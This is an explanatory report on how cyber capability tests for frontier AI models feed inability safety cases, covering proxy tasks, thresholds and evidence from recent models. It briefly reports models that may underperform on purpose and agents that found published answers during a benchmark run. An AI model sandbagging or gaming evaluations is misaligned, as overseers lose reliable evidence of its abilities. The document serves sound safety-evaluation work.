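# How Cyber Capability Tests Are Specified and Linked to Judgements of Unacceptable Risk

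## What a cyber inability argument has to show

Cyber capability tests are exercises in which an AI model attempts hacking tasks under controlled conditions, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a practice network. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) run these tests before a new model is released. They are mainly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because these could help criminals or hostile states carry out attacks they could not manage otherwise. Testing a model on a real target such as a power grid would be dangerous, so testers give it safer tasks and use the scores to infer whether it could help with a real attack.

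A test score alone does not establish whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 practice tasks. Deciding whether its release would pose an unacceptable risk to hospitals or water companies also requires judgements about how closely the tasks resemble real attacks, who would use the model and with what tools, how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, and how much risk is acceptable. Anyone who concludes from the score that the model is safe has made all of these judgements, often without writing them down. Engineers in older industries use a method called the safety case to write such judgements down.

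### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) attributes their spread to criticism of the earlier approach, in which energy, petrochemical and transport companies showed that a product was safe by following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not make companies examine the safety of their systems comprehensively.

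Under the newer method, the company itself has to make the case that its system is safe enough. It states what would count as safe enough and under what conditions its argument holds, then gives the argument and the evidence. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Test results or a checklist of good practices alone are not enough, because they do not explain why the system is safe enough.

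Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some engineers think safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance, warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. They also object that safety cases for AI concentrate on the moment of release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it stayed in the air during tests. This is a serious objection to any general claim that a model is safe. It has less force against the narrower claim that a model lacks some ability, because that claim is about the finished model and not how it was developed.

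### The inability argument

An inability argument claims that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even with no safeguards in place. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares this with three other arguments, using the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). Inability is the simplest of the four, since an infant cannot take the diamond in any setting.

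Clymer and colleagues give a standard form of the inability argument. A red team (people who play the attackers) lists ways the model could cause harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are concrete tests chosen so that a model that fails them could not cause harm in those ways either. The model has to fail the tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of how to do them. The developer also has to show that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that the model will not acquire the ability after release, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers would be.

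Developers were making a loose version of this argument before anyone wrote it out. Their published safety frameworks named dangerous abilities and promised stronger protections once a model reached them, so a test result below that level became the reason for releasing a model without the extra protections. Buhl and colleagues write that system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, "arguably already make inability arguments". The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* makes the same point about everyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe. The unstated assumption is that a model below that level is safe enough, and Buhl and colleagues hold that a proper safety case has to defend it.

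The argument also becomes harder to make as models improve. Clymer and colleagues think it can be very strong for weak systems but expect it to fail for powerful ones, since a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute expects problems sooner, as scores approach the threshold. At that point, it is unclear whether the tests reflect real ability, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is holding back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states more broadly that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". If that is right, an inability argument can make a dangerous ability look unlikely but cannot rule it out.

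### The template and its notation

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set out the cyber version of the argument step by step in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (November 2024), a joint paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK institute. They chose cyber misuse because the near-term risk was relatively well established, and inability because it was the simplest and best understood argument.

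The template by Goemans and colleagues is a proof of concept. It uses a hypothetical AI system with placeholder tasks and scores, and contains no real test results. It also does not set the scores or the level of risk that should count as too high. A developer using the template would have to supply all of this. Goemans and colleagues warn that some of the template's claims could turn out to be false for a real system, which would invalidate the conclusion.

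The notation, called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), sets out an argument as a tree. Claims are statements about the world. Those near the top, such as that the system cannot help attackers, are too vague to test directly. Those at the bottom are specific, such as that the system scored no higher than a junior security professional on a given set of tasks. Evidence supports the bottom claims and can include test results, expert opinion or an outside review. Arguments are the inferences that connect one level to the next. *Security Informed Safety*, by Netkachova and Bloomfield, adds that a claim its author asserts without justification is an assumption.

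A cyber inability argument relies mainly on two kinds of inference. The first, *decomposition*, breaks a claim into parts. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, a developer argues that a system poses no cyber risk by listing the critical ways harm could occur and showing that the risk from each is acceptable. This works only if the list is complete, which the developer has to state as a separate side-claim. As Goemans and colleagues note, it also assumes that many acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

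*Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to test. In their example, the developer replaces the claim that a system is bad at finding vulnerabilities (security flaws) with the claim that it fails a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks. The side-claim is that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world.

Netkachova and Bloomfield give an example of an argument that depends on such a side-claim. At a security conference in 2013, Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to argue that someone could hijack an aeroplane with an Android phone. The attack worked in the simulator, but Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that it would not have worked on certified flight systems, because neither the simulated use nor the simulated environment was realistic. A cyber test can have the opposite error, since a model may fail in the simulation and succeed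 outside it.

The notation can also record doubts of this sort as defeaters, which are stated reasons why the evidence might fail to support a claim. Goemans and colleagues mark several on the tree so that readers can see where the argument could fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which works through part of the template, distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence, even if sound, might not support the claim, as when evaluators under commercial pressure pick tasks that the model does badly at. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself.

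Failure on a task that has no working solution is not evidence of inability. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) provides an example from a general benchmark for AI agents, not a hacking test. The benchmark had 125 tasks that no agent had legitimately passed, but only 78 held up on inspection as candidates for truly unsolved problems. Of the other 47, 14 had a broken reference solution, 8 ran into limits of the test infrastructure, 4 could be passed only through exploits, and 21 lacked adequate evidence that anyone could solve them.

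Developers write safety cases about their own products, so they have reasons not to look too hard for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company also look for them.

### From the top claim to a test score

The top claim in the tree is that the system poses no unacceptable risk of any sort. Goemans and colleagues divide this claim by type of danger (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control) and develop only the cyber branch, which begins with the claim that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.

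The developer then names risk models, which are specific ways harm could occur. Each combines a threat actor, a type of attack and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the system would give this person no uplift, meaning it would not let them perform like an attacker of a higher tier. The next tier up is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of experience.

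Developers cannot test that directly, so they use proxy tasks. The template has one set of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks for finding vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. CTF tasks are security exercises that a player solves by recovering a hidden string, so they can be scored automatically. For each set, the developer chooses a performance threshold, the score that matches a given tier of attacker, and must argue that the tasks and threshold reflect real attacks.

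The next level of the argument covers the evaluation setups, in which the model may attempt the tasks alone or with hints from a human overseer, or people may attempt them with the model's help. The choice of setup matters because each of the main testing methods builds in its own assumptions about the attacker, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The results are at the bottom of the tree and show that the system stayed below the threshold on these tasks in this setup. The developer must also state that the test contained no material errors and that the testers drew out as much ability as the risk model requires.

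A low score is a reason to believe that the system cannot do the tasks, and therefore that it cannot uplift the non-expert. Once the same kind of argument has been made for the other risk models, together these are a reason to believe that the system would not uplift attackers of the familiar kinds. Each step depends on side-claims, and the developer's argument fails if any of them is false for any risk model on the list. A few have no support. Goemans and colleagues, for instance, assume that lack of effort by the testers and deliberate underperformance by the model are the only key reasons why a test might understate ability.

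### Conventional and novel attacks

Risk models cover only known kinds of attack, because a tester can list these and build tasks for them but cannot write a test for a method that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues call attacks conventional if they use techniques that defenders understand and currently observe. They distinguish these from novel attacks, which would use still unknown methods that future AI abilities might make possible.

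For novel attacks the developer therefore relies on measures taken after release. It has to show that it adequately monitors the system, its uses and the wider threat landscape, that it has a procedure for revising the safety case in response to what monitoring finds, and that it has an emergency procedure for taking the system offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters: harm could spread faster than anyone notices and responds, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down their own product. No one can recall copies of a model that the developer has published for anyone to download.

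Barrett and colleagues tried to fill in the missing reasoning with a hypothetical sketch. In the sketch, the developer would detect a new type of attack and withdraw the system within seven days. The premise is that no novel attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, so an AI-enabled one would not either. They do not present the argument as strong, but spelling it out exposes weak points, such as delays between steps or staff who ignore the emergency procedure under pressure.

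Feakins and colleagues criticise this part of the template on formal grounds, because the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. They are right, but there is also a problem of substance: the claim is that the system poses *no* risk of novel attacks, while monitoring and withdrawal could at best limit the damage from one. This part of the template also relies on the developer's conduct after release rather than on the system's inability, so it is closer to the example of the robber in jail than to that of the infant.

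The argument also has a gap for conventional attacks, because the claim Goemans and colleagues make about them concerns only help that lifts a human attacker to a higher tier. It leaves out a model that carries out a familiar attack by itself, and a criminal who uses a model to launch many more attacks at the same level of skill. Goemans and colleagues treat it as logically certain that conventional and novel attacks together cover everything, but that is true only of techniques. They list both omitted cases as subjects for further research, and in 2024 they could call autonomous attacks speculative.

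That description is out of date. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats uplift and autonomy as separate pathways to harm and includes tests for each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of models that are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. A developer who follows the 2024 template exactly today would leave out a danger that others already test for.

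### Testing the easiest risk models

Even among conventional attacks, there are too many combinations of attacker, method and target to test them all. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, those that involve the least sophisticated abilities that could still cause harm. They reason that a system that cannot enable the easiest attacks probably cannot enable harder ones.

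This assumes that the developer knows which attacks are easiest. But some attack methods are kept secret for national security reasons, and Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this problem.

It also assumes that tasks have a single order of difficulty. This is roughly true for human hackers, who learn the basics before the advanced material, but a model could be poor at a chore that any beginner manages and good at spotting a subtle flaw in a large body of code. The template's tiers rank attackers by human skill and resources, while the inference depends on a ranking by what is hard for the model, and the two rankings may differ.

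Risk models differ in their attackers as well as their attacks, and the easiest ones tend to feature the weakest attackers, who also get the least out of an AI model. Goemans and colleagues observe that a person with technical skills could build an automated agent around the model that is more capable than that person using the model directly, and that states may have private data to train it further. They accept lighter efforts to draw out the model's abilities when the attacker is unsophisticated. A model's failure to help a novice under light testing is therefore weak evidence about what an expert could do with it.

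These worries matter less when the model falls far short of the dangerous task. Clymer and colleagues call this a margin of safety, and suggest measuring it by giving the model easier versions of the task. A model that fails even those is unlikely to be dangerous, even if the attacks were ranked slightly wrongly. If a model succeeds at the easiest risk model, the shortcut no longer helps, because the developer can't claim inability for that case and has to argue from safeguards instead.

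### Performance thresholds, capability thresholds and unacceptable risk

Someone who reads that a model is "below the threshold" needs to know which threshold, because three different things go by similar names. Developers have added to the confusion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability levels "risk thresholds".

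| | What it measures | Who sets it | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | A score on a proxy task | The people who design the test | The model scores no higher than a junior security professional on a set of CTF tasks |
| Capability threshold | A level of ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards | The developer | The model can help a non-expert to attack critical infrastructure |
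| Judgement of unacceptable risk | The likelihood and severity of harm | Regulators, ideally; often the developer in practice | The chance that criminals use the model to cause a given amount of damage rises by more than a stated number of percentage points |

Other industries quantify the last of these. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Estimates of risk from AI are too unreliable for that, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to decide mainly by capability thresholds and to use risk thresholds to help set them.

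Capability has become the usual basis for risk thresholds. At the Seoul summit of 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and they could define those thresholds by capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in developers' frameworks. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use such thresholds to trigger stronger controls.

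A model can cross one of these thresholds and not another. If the proxy tasks resemble puzzles more than real attacks, a model may cross the performance threshold and still be of little use to an attacker. A model beyond a capability threshold may pose an acceptable risk if few people are willing and able to misuse it, or if society is well prepared. Koessler and colleagues complained in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was. The most worrying case is a model that stays below every capability threshold but is still dangerous because the developer set a threshold too high. No test score would reveal that mistake, since a score directly shows only whether the model has crossed the performance threshold.

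In their template, Goemans and colleagues state the standard in words, as no "unacceptable" risk, and presume that someone else has already decided what is acceptable after weighing the system's benefits. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make that decision. If no regulator has made it, the decision falls to the developer, which stands to gain from the release.

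## Choosing test tasks that stand for a real attack

The data analyst in the template's example has up to $1,000, several weeks and access to commercial AI models to attack critical national infrastructure, the systems that provide essentials such as energy, water, transport and health care. The attack takes two skills: discovery, which means finding a flaw that would allow unauthorised access or disruption, and exploitation, which means taking advantage of that flaw. Goemans and colleagues test each skill with a separate suite of tasks.

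### The two task suites

The discovery tasks get progressively harder. In the easiest, the model has a short description of a known flaw and must locate it in the code. In harder tasks, it must find flaws that existing scanning tools can detect, and in the hardest, complex new flaws that those tools miss. Goemans and colleagues say only that the exploitation suite measures initial proficiency in techniques such as attacks on websites and operating systems.

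A harder task is not always more relevant to the risk. For example, the non-expert can already run a scanning tool, so a model that only matches one adds little. Neither description mentions the industrial control equipment that runs infrastructure such as a power station or a waterworks. A developer would therefore have to argue that results on ordinary software carry over to that equipment, or that attackers get in through ordinary software anyway.

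For the discovery suite, Goemans and colleagues suggest borrowing from *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 CTF tasks from four hacking competitions. In one task, the model faces a website that asks for a one-time password, and has a copy of the site's code. One file contains a username and password, and another has a flaw that lets a visitor bypass the one-time password. A model that uses both obtains the hidden string. Zhang and colleagues also split 17 of the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, so that a model could earn partial credit. Goemans and colleagues have this kind of question in mind for the discovery suite.

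Zhang and colleagues report one run on the website task by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It failed to name the file with the password flaw, but captured the flag after the next question revealed the file's name. The model failed at a step of discovery but succeeded at exploitation, which is a reason to score the two separately.

### Why testers use capture-the-flag tasks, and what these leave out

CTF tasks are flexible as well as automatically scored. Goemans and colleagues note that designers can adapt the format to many skills and levels of difficulty, and can usually make even an attack on a cyber range (a simulated network) fit it. CTF tasks also test more than knowledge. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), question-and-answer tests are useful early in development but on their own may not reflect an attacker's higher-level skills.

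Competitions also provide a measure of difficulty, because their organisers record how long the fastest human team took to solve each task. In Cybench this ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. When Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in 2024, none could solve a task without hints if the fastest team had needed more than 11 minutes. Models have since passed that limit. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 73% of the institute's expert-level CTF tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

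The institute cautions that even expert-level CTF tasks test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. According to *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), CTF tasks also do not capture staying hidden, keeping access to a machine over time, moving between machines, or dealing with defenders. Daniel Kang, whose laboratory built a rival benchmark from flaws in real web applications, dismisses CTF tasks as essentially training exercises. Zhang and colleagues concede that some resemble puzzles, but say that others closely simulate professional hacking and that carefully chosen tasks can be effective proxies.

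How much these omissions matter depends on whether they make the test easier or harder than a real attack. If a CTF task is easier because nobody is defending the target, a model that fails it would probably fail the real attack too, and the inability argument still holds. The argument is much weaker when the test is harder than a real attack, because a model might fail a difficult cryptography puzzle and still be able to help someone break into a water company that never changed its default passwords.

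CTF tasks are also an unrealistic test of discovery, because the player knows from the start that the software contains an exploitable flaw. A person searching real software does not know this, and may spend days on code that looks dangerous but is not. CTF scores do not reflect such false alarms, because they depend only on whether the player finds the flag.

Another problem with public tasks is that their solutions are public too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a Cybench evaluation in which agents found write-ups online that contained the exact answers. This makes a model look more capable than it is, so it weakens an inability argument less than an error that makes the model look less capable, such as rigid scoring that rejects good work.

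### When failing the tasks counts as evidence

Goemans and colleagues consider test tasks adequate if a model's failure to beat the threshold implies that the risk model is of no concern. Their definition of a proxy task is weaker, since it requires only that performance on the task is correlated with the broader ability. Even if models with higher CTF scores are generally better at real attacks, a low-scoring model that a developer wants to release may still be good enough at them to be dangerous.

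The condition is hard to meet because an inability argument needs an upper bound on a model's ability, and success on a test is more informative than failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model that completes a task can certainly do it, so a test can establish a lower bound on ability, although it is unclear how far that ability carries over to other contexts.

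Goemans and colleagues see two ways to argue that the tasks are good enough. The tasks may resemble steps that the real attack requires, or they may predict success at those steps without resembling them. The first argument holds only if the attacker cannot avoid the step being tested. For instance, an attacker who tricks an employee into handing over a password does not need to find a software flaw. The second argument depends on data about how test scores relate to results elsewhere. Such data are scarce for models that fail the tests, because few people attempt serious attacks with a weak model and publish the outcome.

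A developer can gather evidence by asking security experts how well a given attacker would do on the tasks, or by running experiments in which people of known skill attempt them. Experiments are better in principle, and they also provide the human baselines for setting thresholds. But Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers in a study do not have a criminal's motives or constraints.

They also mention a less familiar kind of evidence, which is whether people can predict a model's results under conditions they have not tried. Alan Chan proposes testing this in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. In his example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator builds a new set of tests, perhaps with a wider range of inputs, and describes them to the developer in detail without letting it run them. The developer predicts whether the model will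 pass each one, and the regulator then checks. If the predictions are little better than chance, the developer probably cannot tell from its own tests how the model will behave elsewhere, and the regulator might demand more testing or block the release.

Chan acknowledges that a developer could run the extra tests and skip the predictions, and that such results may prove impossible to predict well. Inability arguments raise a further problem, because if a model fails 95 of 100 new tasks, anyone who predicts failure every time will be right 95% of the time without understanding anything. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, which would expose this. But the method still uses one set of tests to predict another, so it can show that the results extend to new tests without showing that they extend to a real power company.

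### Biased choices and misleading totals

Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters for this part of the argument. One is commercial pressure to pick tasks that the model does badly on. The other is that abilities interact, so the total score may misrepresent what the model can do.

To guard against both, they suggest that outsiders check the choice of tasks, or that the developer follow a task standard such as the one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A standard format makes tasks easier to share and rerun, but a developer could follow it and still pick 40 tasks that its model happens to fail. An outside check is therefore the stronger remedy.

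A made-up example shows the problem with totals. Suppose there are two suites of 20 tasks each, and one model solves 18 exploitation tasks and 2 discovery tasks, while another solves 10 of each. Both have solved half the tasks, but the first could be far more useful to someone who takes known flaws from a public catalogue, and the second to someone looking for new ones. If a developer combines the suites and sets the threshold at 60%, both models are judged safe. If the developer applies that threshold to each suite separately, the first model exceeds it, with 90% of the exploitation tasks solved.

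Adding up results from different benchmarks is even riskier, because the benchmarks differ in their tasks, tools and scoring. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats such results as complementary evidence and warns that they don't share a common scale or estimate how likely a real incident is.

### Choosing tasks from the costly stages of real attacks

The template starts with an imagined attacker and works down to the tasks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, starts instead with attacks that have already happened. It argues that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap, so tests should concentrate on those stages. The paper compares its method to measuring inflation, with evaluators tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as statisticians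 track the price of a basket of goods.

The researchers analysed records of past incidents and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. They chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, zero-day attacks and two kinds of attack on web applications. They then divided attacks into the seven stages of the "cyberattack chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that developers often use such models to describe threats, and advises developers to state what tools, skills and resources they assume the attacker has.

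To find the expensive stages of an attack, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet and the WannaCry ransomware. For each stage, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much direct spending a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI tools. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources needed for the attack.

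| Stage of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | 3 | 6% |
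| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The exploitation stage, which shares its name with one of the template's suites, accounts for only a tenth of the cost. The stages and suites do not match exactly, because some of the work of finding flaws and preparing exploits belongs to the two stages at the top of the table. But a developer who tests only discovery and exploitation still leaves out other expensive work, such as gathering information about an organisation or building malware that escapes detection.

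Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 CTF challenges from Pattern Labs, an outside company. The challenges were unpublished, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Some required evading detection or operating in a simulated network. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and allowed it 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

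The results by skill were less expected. The model succeeded in 40% of cases at operational security, which covers avoiding detection and hiding who is behind an attack, 30% at developing malware, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues infer that AI shows significant potential for evasion and that evaluators have neglected it. Another possible explanation they give is that the evasion tasks may have depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. The 50 challenges were spread over four skills, so each rate is based on few tasks and the pattern is suggestive at most.

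Google then used the benchmark in its safety testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a version with eight challenges covering four skills. On that version, a later model crossed an early-warning level but did not reach Google's threshold for cyber uplift.

This method has an advantage over the template because it accounts for cost. It can therefore detect when a model lets criminals launch more attacks at the same level of skill, which the template's definition of uplift leaves out. But Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to help defenders set priorities, and they do not say what a low score would rule out. They propose to measure how far AI reduces the cost of each stage, but the test results they publish are success rates. Their basket also reflects past attacks and the ways people used earlier models.

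The cost estimates also fit a more skilled attacker than the template's non-expert. A stage that takes a Google security expert an afternoon may be impossible for a data analyst, so the non-expert's bottlenecks could be at different stages. Google staff chose the attacks, estimated the costs and tested a Google model, so the defeater about biased choices also applies here, although using outside challenges weakens it.

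### Checking the proxies against Claude Mythos Preview

Developers can rarely compare test scores with what a model does in the world. Claude Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic described the model as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for each claim separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*

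The evidence on exploitation is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview often turned a flaw into a way to run any code on the target, which earlier models could rarely do.

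Not everyone had seen such a gap. In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cited the AI Security Institute's tests as evidence that the two models were comparable. Epoch AI explains the disagreement by noting that some of the comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and that both models were close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. Mythos Preview had almost reached the maximum on Cybench, which Goemans and colleagues had suggested as a source of test tasks less than two years before.

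Epoch AI had much less evidence on discovery. It knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it used the flaws that companies were reporting instead. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, one of Anthropic's partners, considered the model as good as elite security researchers.

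But the partners had also received up to $100 million in free credits for using Mythos Preview. They were searching much harder than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The credits are also a reason not to treat the partners as neutral. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

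Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at discovery, but that earlier models were too. Its practical advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious, neither of which a CTF score measures. Uncertainty about how much Mythos Preview improves on its predecessors does not show that it lacks ability. An inability argument depends on how good the model itself is, and the evidence on both skills counts against such an argument.

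Test results from the security company Forescout are consistent with AI models having become able to find vulnerabilities before they could exploit them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that in 2026 all the models Forescout tested could do basic vulnerability research, but only half could produce a working exploit on their own. A year earlier, 55% of the models tested had failed at the research and 93% at developing exploits.

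### Discovery and exploitation as separate proxies

This supports the decision by Goemans and colleagues to use two suites. Discovery and exploitation have improved at different times, and evidence of skill at one is weak evidence of skill at the other. Epoch AI's index measures mostly exploitation, so a reader who took it for a general measure of cyber ability would have wrongly concluded that Mythos Preview was also a large advance in discovery.

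A test with "vulnerability" in its description may not measure whether a model can find one. In the benchmark CyberGym, the model gets a description of a flaw that someone has already found and has to trigger a crash. Even when the model does have to search, the tester decides how much code it searches. In *Needles and haystacks*, a trial by the security company Semgrep on a known flaw, models did much better when they saw only the relevant function than when they had the whole file. A high score on short extracts is therefore weak evidence that a model can search a large program, and a low score on a large program may improve if someone narrows the search.

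Better tests of discovery are appearing. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* describes a successor to CyberGym with 920 tasks from 139 software projects, in which the model must find, demonstrate and repair the flaw. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that when the company (formerly Pattern Labs) made its test environments more realistic, its system began to find real flaws, including three zero-days that the maintainers have since fixed. A test that turns up real zero-days measures the ability to find flaws almost directly. It still cannot prove inability, because a model that finds nothing may have searched code that contained no flaws.

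Goemans and colleagues write of failure "in either task suite", which could mean failing one suite or failing both. A developer can safely treat low scores as reassuring only if the model fails both. A model that cannot find flaws may still help an attacker exploit publicly listed flaws that the target has not yet fixed, and a model that cannot write exploits may still find a flaw that its user passes to someone who can write one.

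Testing each skill separately can miss risks that arise when a model combines them, even if it scores low on both. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at exploitation, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Two of Anthropic's partners also noted that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Goemans and colleagues warn about this kind of interaction. It matters most for the attacker in their example, a data analyst with no security training, who depends on the model to separate real flaws from false alarms, whereas a security professional can check a list of suspected flaws by hand.

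## Setting the score at which a model counts as too capable

A performance threshold needs human baselines, which are measurements or estimates of how well people of known skill do on the same tasks. Without them, it is hard to judge whether a score is high. Suppose a model solves 12 tasks out of 40. If a data analyst with a search engine can solve 11, the model offers the analyst very little. If the analyst can solve only 2, and someone with two years in a security job can solve 10, the model performs at a level the analyst could not reach alone.

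### The tiers of attacker

Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers:

| Tier | Skill and experience | Budget for an operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical, coding or security skills | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill, little or no knowledge of security | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | 1–3 years of professional experience | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks |
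| Cybersecurity practitioner | 3–10 years, with a technical speciality | Up to $1,000 | Not stated |
| Cybersecurity expert | Not defined | Not stated | Not stated |
| Moderately resourced state | Many specialists; includes commercial intrusion companies | $1–10 million | Several months |
| Well-resourced state | Significant expertise in every part of the field | $10 million–$1 billion | Years |

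In the template's example, the system must not raise the data analyst, a technical non-expert, to the level of an apprentice. To set the threshold, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices would do on the tasks with only internet search. The model must then score no higher than the apprentices.

Some attackers have no clear place in this ranking. The four lowest tiers share one budget, and the next defined tier has about a thousand times as much. A criminal gang with $100,000 to spend falls in between, perhaps in the undefined expert tier.

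Each tier also covers a wide range of skill, so the developer has to decide which apprentice's score to use as the threshold. Suppose ten apprentices solve between 8 and 20 of the 40 tasks, with an average of 14. A model that solves 12 is below the average apprentice but better than several of them. Goemans and colleagues do not say whether to use the score of the average apprentice, the weakest or some other.

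Their definitions give the lower tiers access to commercial AI models, but their baseline allows only internet search. This mattered little in 2024, when commercial models were poor at hacking. Today an apprentice with a commercial model would probably score far higher than one with a search engine. The search-only baseline therefore sets a lower threshold, which makes the test stricter. If developers used apprentices with AI instead, the threshold would rise whenever a better model went on sale, and each new model might seem like only a small improvement.

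### Experiments with people

The best baselines come from experiments, such as a randomised trial that RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran for the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people received challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had access to AI models from 2025, and the other half worked without AI.

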